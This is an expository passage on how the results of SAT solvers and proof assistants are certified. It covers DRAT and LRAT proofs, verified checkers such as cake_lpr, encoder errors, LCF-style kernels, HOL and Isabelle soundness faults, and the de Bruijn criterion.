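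The checker uses *unit propagation*, which repeatedly finds a clause with only one literal left that could be true and makes that literal true. This method is fast but weak. It cannot start on the original four clauses, because each has two literals that could be true. A checker would therefore reject a proof consisting only of the empty clause, even though the formula is unsatisfiable. Including the clauses that a solver learns during its search makes the proof checkable, because unit propagation can confirm each one from the clauses before it.

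### What DRAT and LRAT add

Early proof formats spelled out how to derive each new clause from earlier ones by resolution, a rule that combines x ∨ A and ¬x ∨ B into A ∨ B. Such proofs are easy to check but take a lot of space. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) explains that the organisers dropped these formats because no recent participant had wanted to use them. Solvers instead write *clausal proofs*, which simply list the clauses they add.

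The most widely used clausal format, DRAT (Deletion Resolution Asymmetric Tautology), allows two further kinds of step. The first deletes a clause. Solvers discard clauses they no longer need, and a checker that does the same saves time and memory. Deletions need no check, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

The second, a RAT step, adds a clause that need not follow from the formula but keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable. Take a formula with the single clause x ∨ y. The clause x doesn't follow, since y alone could be true. But no clause contains ¬x, so making x true violates no clause. In general, the solver picks a literal l in the new clause C. For every clause D that contains ¬l, the checker confirms by unit propagation that C or the rest of D must be true. If an assignment satisfies the formula but not C, then the rest of every such D is true,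 so switching l to true satisfies C without violating any D. Solvers can use RAT steps to introduce new variables as abbreviations or to exploit symmetries. They seldom need to. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) report in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL* that no top solver in the previous two years' competitions had used this kind of reasoning.

A DRAT proof doesn't record which clauses do the forcing, so the checker has to search for them. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, explain that a single step may require thousands of propagations. Their format, LRAT (Linear RAT), numbers the clauses and lists the ones needed for each step in the order of use. With 1 for x and 2 for y, the proof above becomes:

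5 1 0 1 2 0

6 0 5 3 4 0

Each line gives the new clause's number, its literals, a zero, the hints and another zero. For the first line, the checker assumes ¬x, confirms that clause 1 has exactly one open literal, sets that literal to true, and confirms that clause 2 is now false. A wrong hint can only cause the checker to reject the proof. Because the checker never searches, it doesn't need the elaborate data structures that solvers use for fast propagation, which makes it quicker and simple enough to prove correct.

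The hints can come from an untrusted program. In the arrangement that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues describe, the solver writes a DRAT proof, an unverified tool called DRAT-trim converts it to LRAT, and a verified checker tests the result. The converter may even turn a faulty DRAT proof into a correct LRAT proof. They proved the following theorem about their checker in the proof assistant Coq:

for every formula c and every source of hints O: if refute(c, O) = true, then c is unsatisfiable

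### What proofs cost and which errors they expose

Checking a DRAT proof typically takes about twice as long as solving the problem, according to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021), while checking an LRAT proof takes negligible time. To produce the hints that LRAT requires, Pollitt and colleagues changed the solver CaDiCaL to write LRAT directly, which slowed it by about 5%. Producing and checking the proofs together added 30% to the solving time, compared with 180% for the DRAT procedure used in competitions. They also wrote a tool that removes steps the empty clause doesn't depend on, which often makes a proof two to three times smaller.

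The annual SAT Competition has required proofs in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013 and from every solver in its main track since 2020. Its 2026 rules, set out in *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, disqualify a solver for one wrong answer or proof. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that solvers had 5,000 seconds per problem and checkers had 45,000. A problem counts as unsolved if the checker runs out of time.

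*The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports no wrong proofs that year, but checkers ran out of time on 44 proofs. In 2025 the competition moved to machines with less memory, and checking failed on some large proofs. As early as 2014, a few runs had produced proofs of more than 100 gigabytes, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*.

Solvers that run on many processors are harder to certify, and the 2026 rules don't require proofs from them. SAtRes, the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, entered one version without proof checking and one that checked its proofs as it ran. The first won the parallel track. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the second did much worse, though it also used a different underlying solver. The group has since developed PalRUP, a format that lets many processors write and check a proof in parallel. With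 colleagues, it also built a formally verified checker that works while the solver runs. *FMCAD'26* (2026) reports that this takes less than 20% more running time than unverified checking of the same kind.

Proof checking also helps developers find bugs. Pollitt and colleagues built a checker into CaDiCaL and ran the solver on large numbers of generated inputs, which made errors much easier to find and fix. When they did the same with an earlier version that wrote partly hinted proofs, some proofs failed immediately. These failures did not necessarily mean that the solver's answers were wrong.

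Philipp also found wrong answers by comparing solvers with verified checkers and other independent tools. The solver z3 reported that no subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} contains 0 and gives B ∪ B four elements, although {0, 1, 2, 3} itself does. Another solver, clasp, reported that a set of rules with two solutions had none, because a simplification step had wrongly dropped some of the choices the rules allowed. Philipp reported the faults in clasp on 18 November 2026, and its maintainers had fixed them by 21 November.

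### A proof of 200 terabytes

Three whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. For more than two decades, mathematicians had wondered whether one could divide the positive whole numbers into two parts so that neither contains such a triple. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that this is impossible. They showed that such a division exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

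The formula has a variable xᵢ for each number i, which is true if i is in the first part. Each triple (a, b, c) adds two clauses, xₐ ∨ x_b ∨ x_c and ¬xₐ ∨ ¬x_b ∨ ¬x_c, which prevent its three numbers from all being in the same part. A computer can check a division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, but to show that no valid division exists for 7,825, the solver has to rule out every possible one.

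Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days, or 35,000 processor hours. The complete proof has three parts. One justifies the initial simplifications, including the choice to put 2,520 in the first set, which is harmless because the two sets are interchangeable. Another refutes each of the million cases, and the last shows that the cases cover every possibility.

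The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression, so the researchers instead published a 68-gigabyte file that describes only how to split the problem. Anyone who wants to check the result has to repeat much of the work. Regenerating the proof from this file takes about 13,000 processor hours, and checking it takes another 16,000.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check with a formally verified checker. The checker's developers generated the proof again and added hints, which increased its size from 175 to 389 terabytes. The checker needed at most 67 megabytes of memory, but it took 2,608 processor days, about five times as long as solving the problem.

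A small part of the reason for the result fits on a page. If 2,520 is in the first part, every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in the first part and 625 and 7,800 in the second. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², adding 7,825 to either part would complete a Pythagorean triple. But showing that every valid division places these four numbers this way still requires the enormous case analysis.

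### A checker proved correct down to its machine code

Even after a checking algorithm has been proved correct, someone has to turn it into source code, add code that reads the files, and compile the program, and each step can introduce errors. Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen closed these gaps between the proof and the running program in cake_lpr, which checks LRAT proofs and an extension, LPR, that permits shorter proofs of some hard problems. They wrote it in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4.

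The theorem about cake_lpr applies to the compiled program. If the program prints its success message, then the input file exists and contains an unsatisfiable formula in the standard format. The theorem also guarantees that the program terminates without crashing, although it may stop with an error message if it runs out of memory. The trusted base no longer includes the compiler or the code that reads the formula, but it includes HOL4, the mathematical model of the processor, and assumptions about how the operating system handles files.

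Users can split a very large proof into sections and run cake_lpr on several machines, each checking one section. A further theorem covers the combined result if the users set up the runs correctly. The program prints a fingerprint of its input files to help users notice if two machines worked on different files. The fingerprint guards against mistakes, but the developers did not prove that it resists deliberate forgery.

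On one set of benchmarks, the verified checker cake_lpr took about ten times as long as an unverified checker written in C. Peter Lammich has since built a verified checker that reads the proof while the solver is still writing it and is as fast as the optimised unverified checker lrat-trim. Philipp had AI agents write and verify another, which was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr on 29 proofs. But its users have to trust the ordinary Rust compiler, so its guarantees differ from cake_lpr's.

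### Proofs that can count

Clauses are a clumsy way to express counting. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, by which three pigeons don't fit into two holes if each hole holds at most one. For n + 1 pigeons and n holes, every resolution proof is exponentially long. *Pseudo-Boolean* proofs avoid this by working with inequalities in which true counts as 1 and false as 0.

Let a, b and c mean that the first, second and third pigeon is in hole 1. Since no two pigeons can share the hole,

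¬a + ¬b ≥ 1, ¬a + ¬c ≥ 1, ¬b + ¬c ≥ 1

Adding these gives 2¬a + 2¬b + 2¬c ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives a right-hand side of 1.5, which one can round up to 2 because the left-hand side is a whole number:

¬a + ¬b + ¬c ≥ 2

So at least two pigeons are not in hole 1, and the same argument works for hole 2. Each pigeon must also be in some hole, which gives three more inequalities, each with 1 on the right. The right sides add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. On the left, each of the six variables appears once with its negation, and each pair adds up to 1, so the total is 6. Adding the inequalities therefore gives 6 ≥ 7, a contradiction that completes the proof.

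Linear programming also proves bounds by multiplying inequalities by constants and adding them. Rounding can prove more because it relies on the variables being whole numbers. The same proofs can certify that a solution to a minimisation problem is optimal. The solver supplies the solution and a proof that no other solution has a lower objective value.

VeriPB is a proof format and checker for such arguments. It accepts high-level steps, such as ruling out symmetric copies of a solution, and translates them into a small set of basic rules. A verified program, CakePB, can check the translated proof. *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) notes that the proof need not explain how a solver found a symmetry or why it chose that one. The winner of the 2026 SAT Competition's main track combined a conventional solver with Satsuma, a tool for exploiting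 symmetries. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (2026) describes new techniques in Satsuma whose proofs use a different system, substitution redundancy. The 2026 competition accepted both kinds of proof, according to SAT Competition's *Output Format*.

Producing and checking proofs still takes a long time for some optimisation methods. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports on a solver that tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Writing proofs increased its median running time by 19%, but for a tenth of the problems the time rose by a factor of more than 4.61. Six of the 701 problems it had solved without proofs now took too long to solve. Its developers judged that checking the proofs was too slow for practical use, though they had not tried to optimise it.

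### From the formula back to the problem

A proof of unsatisfiability is about a formula, but users usually care about a hardware design, a graph or a set of numbers. A program called an *encoder* translates the user's problem into the formula. If the encoder translates it incorrectly, a correct proof about the formula does not prove anything about the problem.

Suppose an encoder for the Pythagorean problem computes c for each pair a < b by wrongly rounding the square root of a² + b² down to an integer. It then treats (1, 2, 2), (1, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 3) as triples. The resulting clauses require 1, 2 and 3 to be in three different parts, but there are only two. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and every sound checker will accept a correct proof of this, even though the numbers 1, 2 and 3 contain no Pythagorean triple.

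An encoding error is less dangerous when the solver finds a satisfying assignment, because one can translate the assignment back and test it against the original problem. For an impossibility result, the encoder only has to ensure that every solution of the problem corresponds to an assignment that satisfies the formula. Leaving out a constraint does no harm, since a formula that is unsatisfiable without it is also unsatisfiable with it, but adding a wrong constraint can rule out real solutions.

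Heule and colleagues suggest either proving the encoder correct or keeping it short enough to check by hand. Their own encoder is 19 lines of C. Other encodings involve more mathematics. Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a SAT solver to find how many points in the plane guarantee an empty convex hexagon, and Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues later proved in the proof assistant Lean that their SAT formula correctly represents the geometric problem.

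PBLean (Szeider, 2026), released in February, offers a similar guarantee for pseudo-Boolean proofs by turning a VeriPB proof into a Lean theorem. CakePB, by comparison, only prints a verdict, which mathematicians cannot use as a step in a larger formal proof. For each type of problem, PBLean combines an encoder written in Lean, a proof that no solution exists if the encoded constraints are unsatisfiable, and the imported proof that they are unsatisfiable.

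One of Szeider's examples is the problem of finding a graph's largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The encoder uses a variable xᵥ for each vertex v, the constraint ¬xᵤ + ¬xᵥ ≥ 1 for each edge, and a constraint that the variables add up to at least k. If these constraints are unsatisfiable, no such set has k vertices. Szeider applied this to Paley graphs, which have the vertices 0 to p − 1 for certain primes p and an edge between any two vertices whose difference is a nonzero square modulo p. The largest set has six vertices for p = 97 but only five for p = 101. The proof for p = 101 has about 63,000 lines. PBLean took 200 seconds to check it, while the solver took 29 seconds to find the answer.

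To reach this size, PBLean runs its checker as compiled code. Szeider proved the checker sound, but running it this way adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. The alternative, building a full Lean proof from basic steps, took 20 seconds for p = 29 and more than a minute for every larger graph tested.

In hardware and software verification, the encoder often has to translate arithmetic on machine numbers into clauses about single bits. Philipp's AI agents proved in Isabelle that their translation produces an unsatisfiable formula exactly when the original constraints are unsatisfiable. The program that reads the constraints was not verified. Reviewers planted 18 errors in it to check its test suite, which missed 15 of them. Three of the missed errors could have led to false results, for example by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which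 catch all 18 errors.

A solver can also misread a correctly written problem. Sundance, a recent solver for program verification, ignored commands that withdraw earlier constraints. Given an input whose only contradiction involved withdrawn constraints, it returned "unsatisfiable" and produced a proof. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because it validly refuted the formula Sundance had built. To prevent this, Philipp's checkers for this kind of input read the user's original file directly, including the commands that withdraw constraints, and accept only proofs based on constraints still in force.

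## LCF-style kernels: theorems as a protected data type

Some proof assistants check each step of a proof and then discard it, a design that arose from a shortage of memory. In 1972 Robin Milner wrote Stanford LCF, an interactive proof checker for Dana Scott's "Logic for Computable Functions". Users split a goal into subgoals with a fixed set of commands, and the program recorded the whole formal proof. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recalls that the laboratory's computer, which dozens of researchers shared, could address little more than 1 megabyte. Large proofs filled the memory, and users could not easily add their own proof commands.

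Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and solved both problems in a successor, Edinburgh LCF. It performed the steps of a proof but kept only the resulting theorems. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* compares this to a mathematics lecturer who wipes a small blackboard to make room for the next part of a proof.

Once the proof is discarded, the system needs another way to distinguish a theorem from a formula that somebody typed in. Milner used the type system of ML ("metalanguage"), a programming language that he and his assistants designed for the purpose. Theorems have their own type, `thm`, and only the inference rules can produce values of that type. According to the system's manual, quoted in *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025), this security "releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs".

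### A kernel in a few lines

The following program in OCaml, a modern dialect of ML, is a complete kernel for a logic whose only connective is "implies". It represents a theorem as a list of hypotheses and a conclusion.

```
type term = Var of string | Imp of term * term

module Kernel : sig
  type thm
  val assume : term -> thm
  val disch  : term -> thm -> thm
  val mp     : thm -> thm -> thm
  val dest   : thm -> term list * term
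end = struct
  type thm = Theorem of term list * term
  let assume p = Theorem ([p], p)
  let disch p (Theorem (hyps, q)) =
    Theorem (List.filter (fun h -> h <> p) hyps, Imp (p, q))
  let mp (Theorem (hyps1, c)) (Theorem (hyps2, p)) =
    match c with
    | Imp (a, q) when a = p -> Theorem (hyps1 @ hyps2, q)
    | _ -> failwith "mp"
  let dest (Theorem (hyps, c)) = (hyps, c)
end
```

The part between `sig` and the first `end` lists what the rest of the program may use. It names the type `thm` but hides how the kernel builds its values, so `thm` is an *abstract type*. Three functions return theorems. `assume` derives p from the hypothesis p. `mp` (modus ponens) derives q from p → q and p. `disch` removes a hypothesis p from a theorem with conclusion q and concludes p → q. The fourth function, `dest`, lets other code read a theorem but not make one.

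Write Γ ⊢ p for "p follows from the hypotheses Γ". Five calls prove a small theorem:

```
open Kernel
let p = Var "p" and q = Var "q"
let th1 = assume (Imp (p, q))      (* p → q ⊢ p → q          *)
let th2 = assume p                 (* p ⊢ p                  *)
let th3 = mp th1 th2               (* p → q, p ⊢ q           *)
let th4 = disch (Imp (p, q)) th3   (* p ⊢ (p → q) → q        *)
let th5 = disch p th4              (* ⊢ p → ((p → q) → q)    *)
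```

A forger might try to get q without any hypotheses:

```
let fake = Theorem ([], q)         (* Error: Unbound constructor Theorem *)
let fake : thm = ([], q)           (* Error: a pair is not a thm         *)
```

The type checker rejects both lines before the program runs. The call `mp th2 th1` has the right types, but it misapplies the rule and raises an exception at run time because the conclusion of `th2` is not an implication.

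Every theorem is therefore the result of a finite series of calls to the three rules. If each rule yields a true conclusion whenever its inputs are true, every theorem is true. The type system does not check that the rules meet this condition. If the programmer had forgotten the test `a = p` in `mp`, the code would still pass the type checker, but applying `mp` to the hypothesis p → q and the unrelated theorem q → q would give q under that hypothesis. Discharging the hypothesis would then give ⊢ (p → q) → q, which is false when p and q are both false.

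### Tactics

Writing long proofs one rule at a time is tedious, so Edinburgh LCF let users write ML functions that could call the rules thousands of times. Milner's *tactics* also let them work backwards from the goal. A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals, together with a function that turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. To prove p → ((p → q) → q), for example, a tactic might return the subgoal (p → q) → q with p as a hypothesis, plus the function `disch p`, which turns a theorem for the subgoal into a theorem for the original goal.

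*Tacticals* combine tactics into larger ones. Harrison's *HOL Light* proves that m + n = n + m for all natural numbers by joining two tactics with the tactical `THEN`. The first tactic applies induction, which splits the goal into cases for m = 0 and m + 1. The second proves both cases by rewriting them with known equations.

Tactics can produce theorems only by calling the kernel, so they may be arbitrarily complicated, use search or contain errors. A bad tactic may fail, run forever or return a true theorem that differs from the goal. A simple comparison of the theorem with the goal at the end catches the last problem. Users don't have to trust any of the several dozen pages of code in Harrison's procedure for real arithmetic.

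Edinburgh LCF did not apply this idea fully. According to Gordon, its simplifier, a large program that rewrites formulas, was built into the system as a primitive. Lawrence Paulson later rewrote it in Cambridge LCF as an ordinary function that calls the basic rules.

### HOL Light

Gordon adapted LCF to higher-order logic, in which one can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects. The resulting system, HOL, has several descendants, including John Harrison's HOL Light. HOL Light has one of the smallest kernels, with ten rules of inference. In the table, λx. t stands for the function that takes x to t, and ⇔ is equality between statements.

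| Rule | Given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | nothing | ⊢ t = t |
| TRANS | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u |
| MK_COMB | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ u = v | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s(u) = t(v) |
| ABS | Γ ⊢ s = t, with x not free in Γ | Γ ⊢ (λx. s) = (λx. t) |
| BETA | nothing | ⊢ (λx. t) x = t |
| ASSUME | nothing | p ⊢ p |
| EQ_MP | Γ ⊢ p ⇔ q and Δ ⊢ p | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | Γ ⊢ p and Δ ⊢ q | (Γ − {q}) ∪ (Δ − {p}) ⊢ p ⇔ q |
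| INST | Γ ⊢ p | the same theorem with terms in place of free variables |
| INST_TYPE | Γ ⊢ p | the same theorem with types in place of type variables |

HOL Light defines even "and", "or" and "not" in terms of equality, so they are not primitive. "True", for example, abbreviates (λp. p) = (λp. p), which REFL proves. Hurd (2011), in *necessity of the primitive inference rules*, points out that one of the ten rules, TRANS, which derives s = u from s = t and t = u, is redundant. The equation s = t is the function "equals s" applied to t. REFL proves that this function equals itself, MK_COMB combines that with t = u to give (s = t) ⇔ (s = u), and EQ_MP then uses s = t to derive s = u.

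The kernel also has three axioms: the equality of the functions λx. t(x) and t, a form of the axiom of choice, and the existence of an infinite type. Two further operations define new constants and new types. Users can add their own axioms, so anyone who relies on a theorem should check the list of axioms the system keeps.

Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* puts the HOL Light kernel at about 400 lines, and pqnelson's *HOL Light* counts 396 in a 2016 version, excluding comments and blank lines. Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* counts 900 lines, including supporting library code. On the same basis, it counts about 11,500 lines of OCaml and 1,600 lines of C in the logical core of Coq, which has a richer logic.

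### Datatypes and recursion by "honest toil"

Part of that difference comes from datatypes, such as lists and trees, and from recursive functions, which call themselves. Coq's kernel has built-in rules for both, whereas HOL Light constructs them from the basic logic.

The natural numbers are the simplest example. The axiom of infinity provides a function f from some type to itself that never maps two objects to the same value, and there is at least one object that f never returns. If we call one such object zero and read f as "add one", the natural numbers are the smallest set that contains zero and is closed under f. Induction needs no axiom of its own, because any set that contains zero and is closed under f must include the smallest such set. Similar constructions produce lists and trees. Tom Melham wrote a program for HOL that takes a description of a datatype, constructs the datatype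 this way, and proves its induction and recursion principles. The corresponding programs for LCF had asserted those principles as new axioms.

Recursive functions need more care. If a system accepted the equation g(n) = g(n) + 1 as an axiom, subtracting g(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1. A program outside the kernel must therefore first prove that some function satisfies the equation, usually by showing that each recursive call has a smaller argument in an ordering without infinite descending chains. It would find no such proof for g, so the definition would fail.

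In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues for this approach, quoting Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". He wrote it after a fault was found in the kernel of Lean, which also has built-in datatypes. He admits that the toil is "like breaking rocks" and that he doesn't know exactly why systems such as Lean and Coq cannot derive recursion from a simpler basis. But an error in code outside the kernel cannot create a false theorem. By contrast, Adams lists faults within Coq's kernel involving its termination analysis and datatypes with more than 255 constructors.

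Paulson created Isabelle, so he has a stake in this argument, but he ranks HOL Light and HOL4, another descendant of HOL, above Isabelle for soundness. His argument is limited because even when users rely on definitions instead of new axioms, the kernel must still check which definitions are harmless. Both HOL and Isabelle have had errors in that check.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee is that every value of type `thm` follows from the axioms and definitions made so far in the running session. A true conclusion requires four things:

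- The logic is sound, and any added axioms are true.
- The kernel's code implements the logic correctly.
- The programming language prevents all other code from creating or altering theorems.
- The compiler, the runtime system and the machine work correctly.

Flyspeck, a project led by the mathematician Tom Hales, relied heavily on this guarantee. It was completed in 2014 and proved the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. Hales offered cash for proofs of some 700 lemmas, and around ten people contributed. A contribution could contain any code, as long as it added no axioms and proved the agreed statement. Adams reports that the main part came to about 450,000 lines of ML and 1.3 billion primitive inferences.

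Accepting arbitrary code is safe only if the third condition holds, and in HOL Light it did not. OCaml used to let programs change the letters of a string in place, and HOL Light stores the names of constants as strings. Adams proves a falsehood in five lines of code. The code changes the stored name of the constant in the theorem ⊢ T ("true") from T to F ("false"). It then combines the altered theorem with ⊢ F ⇔ F using EQ_MP, which yields a new theorem ⊢ F with its own copy of the name. Finally, it changes the first name back, so the⊢ F theorem is the only trace left. Harrison had already acknowledged the weakness.

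OCaml has made strings immutable by default since 2017, but its undocumented function `Obj.magic` still lets a script pass off a value of any type as a theorem. A script can also define a second, unprotected type called `thm`, and later users may not notice the substitution. To show how hard such tricks can be to notice, Adams altered a published fragment of Flyspeck so that HOL Light accepted a false lemma, then challenged readers to work out how. Isabelle uses Standard ML, which has neither mutable strings nor arbitrary type conversion, but Adams estimates Isabelle's core at 18,000 lines.

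A sceptic who doesn't trust the kernel has no record of the proof to examine and can only rerun the scripts on the same system, which means trusting the same kernel again. The main part of Flyspeck takes about five hours to run, but its 23,000 nonlinear inequalities take about 5,000 processor hours, divided among some 600 sessions. A theorem exists only inside one running program, so the final session had to accept these results as an assumption, after a separate routine had checked that the sessions used compatible definitions. Harrison notes that it is easy to modify an LCF-style kernel so that it writes out each proof for another program to recheck.

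### Faults in HOL and Isabelle

The first versions of HOL allowed a user to define a new constant c as any closed term t. Gordon writes that the rule seemed "obviously correct", but Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that it was unsound. The problem involved type variables, which stand for arbitrary types. Let t be the statement "any two objects of type α are equal", where α is a type variable. This statement is true for a type with one member and false for a type with two. The constant c is a truth value, so its type doesn't mention α. Substituting each type for α in the definition therefore proves both that c is true and that c is false. HOL's developers added a condition that excludes such definitions, and Andrew Pitts then wrote an informal proof that the corrected rules preserve consistency.

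Substitution has caused trouble repeatedly. Rob Arthan, in *article format wording about constants*, gives an example that several versions of HOL once got wrong. A function takes two arguments, both named x, the first a number and the second of type α, and tests whether the first equals 1. It is a theorem that the function returns "true" when applied to 1 and any y. If α is then replaced with the type of numbers, both variables have the same name and the same type, so unless the kernel renames one, the test refers to the second argument instead of the first. The result is a theorem that every number equals 1.

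Ray Toal found a related fault in HOL and used it to prove something like 1 = 2, as Homeier (2007) recalls. The rule INST_TYPE mishandled type variables in a theorem's hypotheses. Homeier dates the discovery to 1994. This fits the revision history of Gordon, Milner and Wadsworth's *f-inst.l*, a HOL source file, which records a repair to INST_TYPE on 25 January of that year. In the same exchange, Konrad Slind, another HOL developer, remembered a later fault that a colleague had found by reading the kernel closely to modify it.

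Isabelle's best-known faults come from overloading, which lets one constant have different definitions at different types. Isabelle must ensure that these definitions aren't circular. Adams reports that the developers repaired an inconsistency in the 2005 version, and that Ondřej Kunčar found another in the repaired mechanism of Isabelle2013-2. While trying to prove that Isabelle's definitions are consistent, Kunčar and Andrei Popescu later found that a circular definition could also involve a type. For example, a user could declare a truth value c without defining it, introduce a type T whose members are "true" and c, and then define c as "T has two different members". If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two, so c is true.

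Kubota complained that Isabelle's documentation doesn't strictly separate the kernel from the rest of the system, which makes it hard to say whether such a fault lies in the kernel. Makarius Wenzel, who maintains Isabelle, observes that HOL's kernel already went beyond the original LCF design by including checked definitions.

A recent fault in Isabelle was clearly outside the kernel. Users can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof while they work, and the command that builds a finished project is supposed to reject it. In Isabelle2025-1, released in December 2025, that command accepted `sorry` because a changed default setting made the system treat the build as interactive work. A successful build in that release therefore did not show that a project's proofs were complete. *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026) announced the replacement in January 2026.

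People disagree about how much these faults matter. In a 2012 discussion that Schmalz started on Isabelle's mailing list, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug in a theorem prover spoil a piece of work, though he had seen unrealistic models and wrong axioms spoil many. Harrison mentions at least one case, without naming the system, in which a prover's announced solution to an open problem turned out to rest on a bug. Adams replied to Paulson that the experience came from universities and a few reputable companies. He argued that once firms outsource proofs to contractors under commercial pressure, some contractors will exploit such weaknesses deliberately. Paulson's experience is of people who were trying to find real proofs, and such people rarely produce by accident the unusual combinations of names, types or definitions that most of the known faults need. We can therefore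 infer little from it about a producer that searches for whatever the kernel will accept.

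## The de Bruijn criterion: stored proofs that anyone can recheck

A proof assistant can store each proof as a complete record of logical steps, rather than discarding it as LCF-style systems do. Anyone can then recheck the proof with their own program. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* by offering "the possibility of independent checking by a small program".

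The stored proof may be several megabytes long. The checker can still be small enough for a mathematician or logician to read in full, because it only has to confirm that each step follows one of a few logical rules.

### Automath

The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Dechesne and Nederpelt (2012), in *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his road to Automath*, describe how he and a doctoral student once needed a lemma that neither could picture. De Bruijn took a large sheet of paper, wrote the known facts in the upper left corner and the goal in the lower right, and worked from both ends until they met. The shape of the formulas determined almost every step, and he didn't need to understand the concepts. He realised that a computer could help with such work, and in 1967 he designed the first version of what became Automath, a formal language for mathematics.

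De Bruijn wanted computers to check proofs that somebody had already found, while most other researchers in the field wanted computers to find proofs. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, he compares a theorem prover to a professor, who does the harder work but may choose the topics. A checker is like a student, who has the easier job but has to understand whatever the professor teaches.

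The main test was *Grundlagen der Analysis*, Edmund Landau's textbook on the number systems. L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated the whole book into Automath, and a computer in Eindhoven finished checking it in October 1975. According to Dechesne and Nederpelt, the translation filled about 500 pages and the checking program's code only a few. De Bruijn adds that the translation's length and the checking time both grew in proportion to the length of the original. In a badly designed system, both can grow exponentially. The checking was always fast enough, but memory was a problem.

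The hardware, the operating system and the compiler can all contain errors, and de Bruijn wrote, "I do not see how we ever can get to an absolute guarantee". He didn't think it would help much if a system could prove itself correct. If we doubt a story, we should look for support from somebody other than the narrator.

### Scripts and proof objects

Users of modern proof assistants usually write a *proof script*, a series of instructions for finding a proof. The system carries out the instructions and produces a *proof object*, which contains the logical steps that the checker verifies. Scripts can be hard to follow. Barendregt and Wiedijk print a script for the proof assistant Coq that proves that the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits, and remark that even a Coq specialist would need a computer to understand it.

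The following Lean script proves that "p and q" implies "q and p":

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact And.right h
  · exact And.left h
```

The instruction `intro h` assumes p ∧ q and gives the name h to its proof. `constructor` splits the goal q ∧ p into the two goals q and p, and the last two lines prove them from h. Lean turns this script into a proof object:

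```
fun (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The proof object is a function that takes any proof of p ∧ q and returns a proof of q ∧ p. It uses three simpler functions, each of which corresponds to a logical rule for "and":

- `And.left` turns a proof of A ∧ B into a proof of A.
- `And.right` turns a proof of A ∧ B into a proof of B.
- `And.intro` turns a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of A ∧ B.

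In programming, every expression has a type, as 7 has the type "natural number". Lean also treats statements as types, so a proof of p ∧ q has the type p ∧ q. The checker works out the type of the proof object from the inside outwards:

1. `h` has the type p ∧ q, because the function declares it that way.
2. `And.right h` has the type q.
3. `And.left h` has the type p.
4. `And.intro` combines these two, in this order, into a proof of type q ∧ p.
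5. The whole function therefore has the type p ∧ q → q ∧ p.
6. This is the statement of the theorem, so the checker accepts the proof.

A faulty proof can fail in two ways. The expression `And.right (And.left h)` has no type, because `And.left h` is a proof of p and `And.right` needs a proof of an "and" statement. Swapping the arguments of `And.intro` leaves every expression with a type, but the whole proof then has type p ∧ q → p ∧ q. It is a valid proof of a different theorem, so the comparison in the last step fails.

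Checking a proof therefore means checking a type. The functions stand for the rules of the logic, so an expression has a type only if it applies every rule correctly. The checker never has to search for a proof. Barendregt and Wiedijk point out that an algorithm can decide whether a given object proves a given statement, although no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof.

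De Bruijn explains the idea with the ordinary words "is a". Suppose a theorem covers every real number x with f(x) > 3. To apply it to a + b, one has to supply a + b and a proof that f(a + b) > 3. The machine checks that the first is a real number and that the second is a proof of the inequality. It does both checks in the same way, so it needn't distinguish numbers from proofs. Haskell Curry and William Howard had found the same correspondence, which is now usually named after them.

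### From a Lean script to an independent checker

Lean separates finding proofs from checking them. Its front end reads the user's text, fills in missing details and runs the tactics. As with LCF tactics, none of this code has to be correct, because it must produce a proof object for the kernel to check. According to Lean's language reference, the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms".

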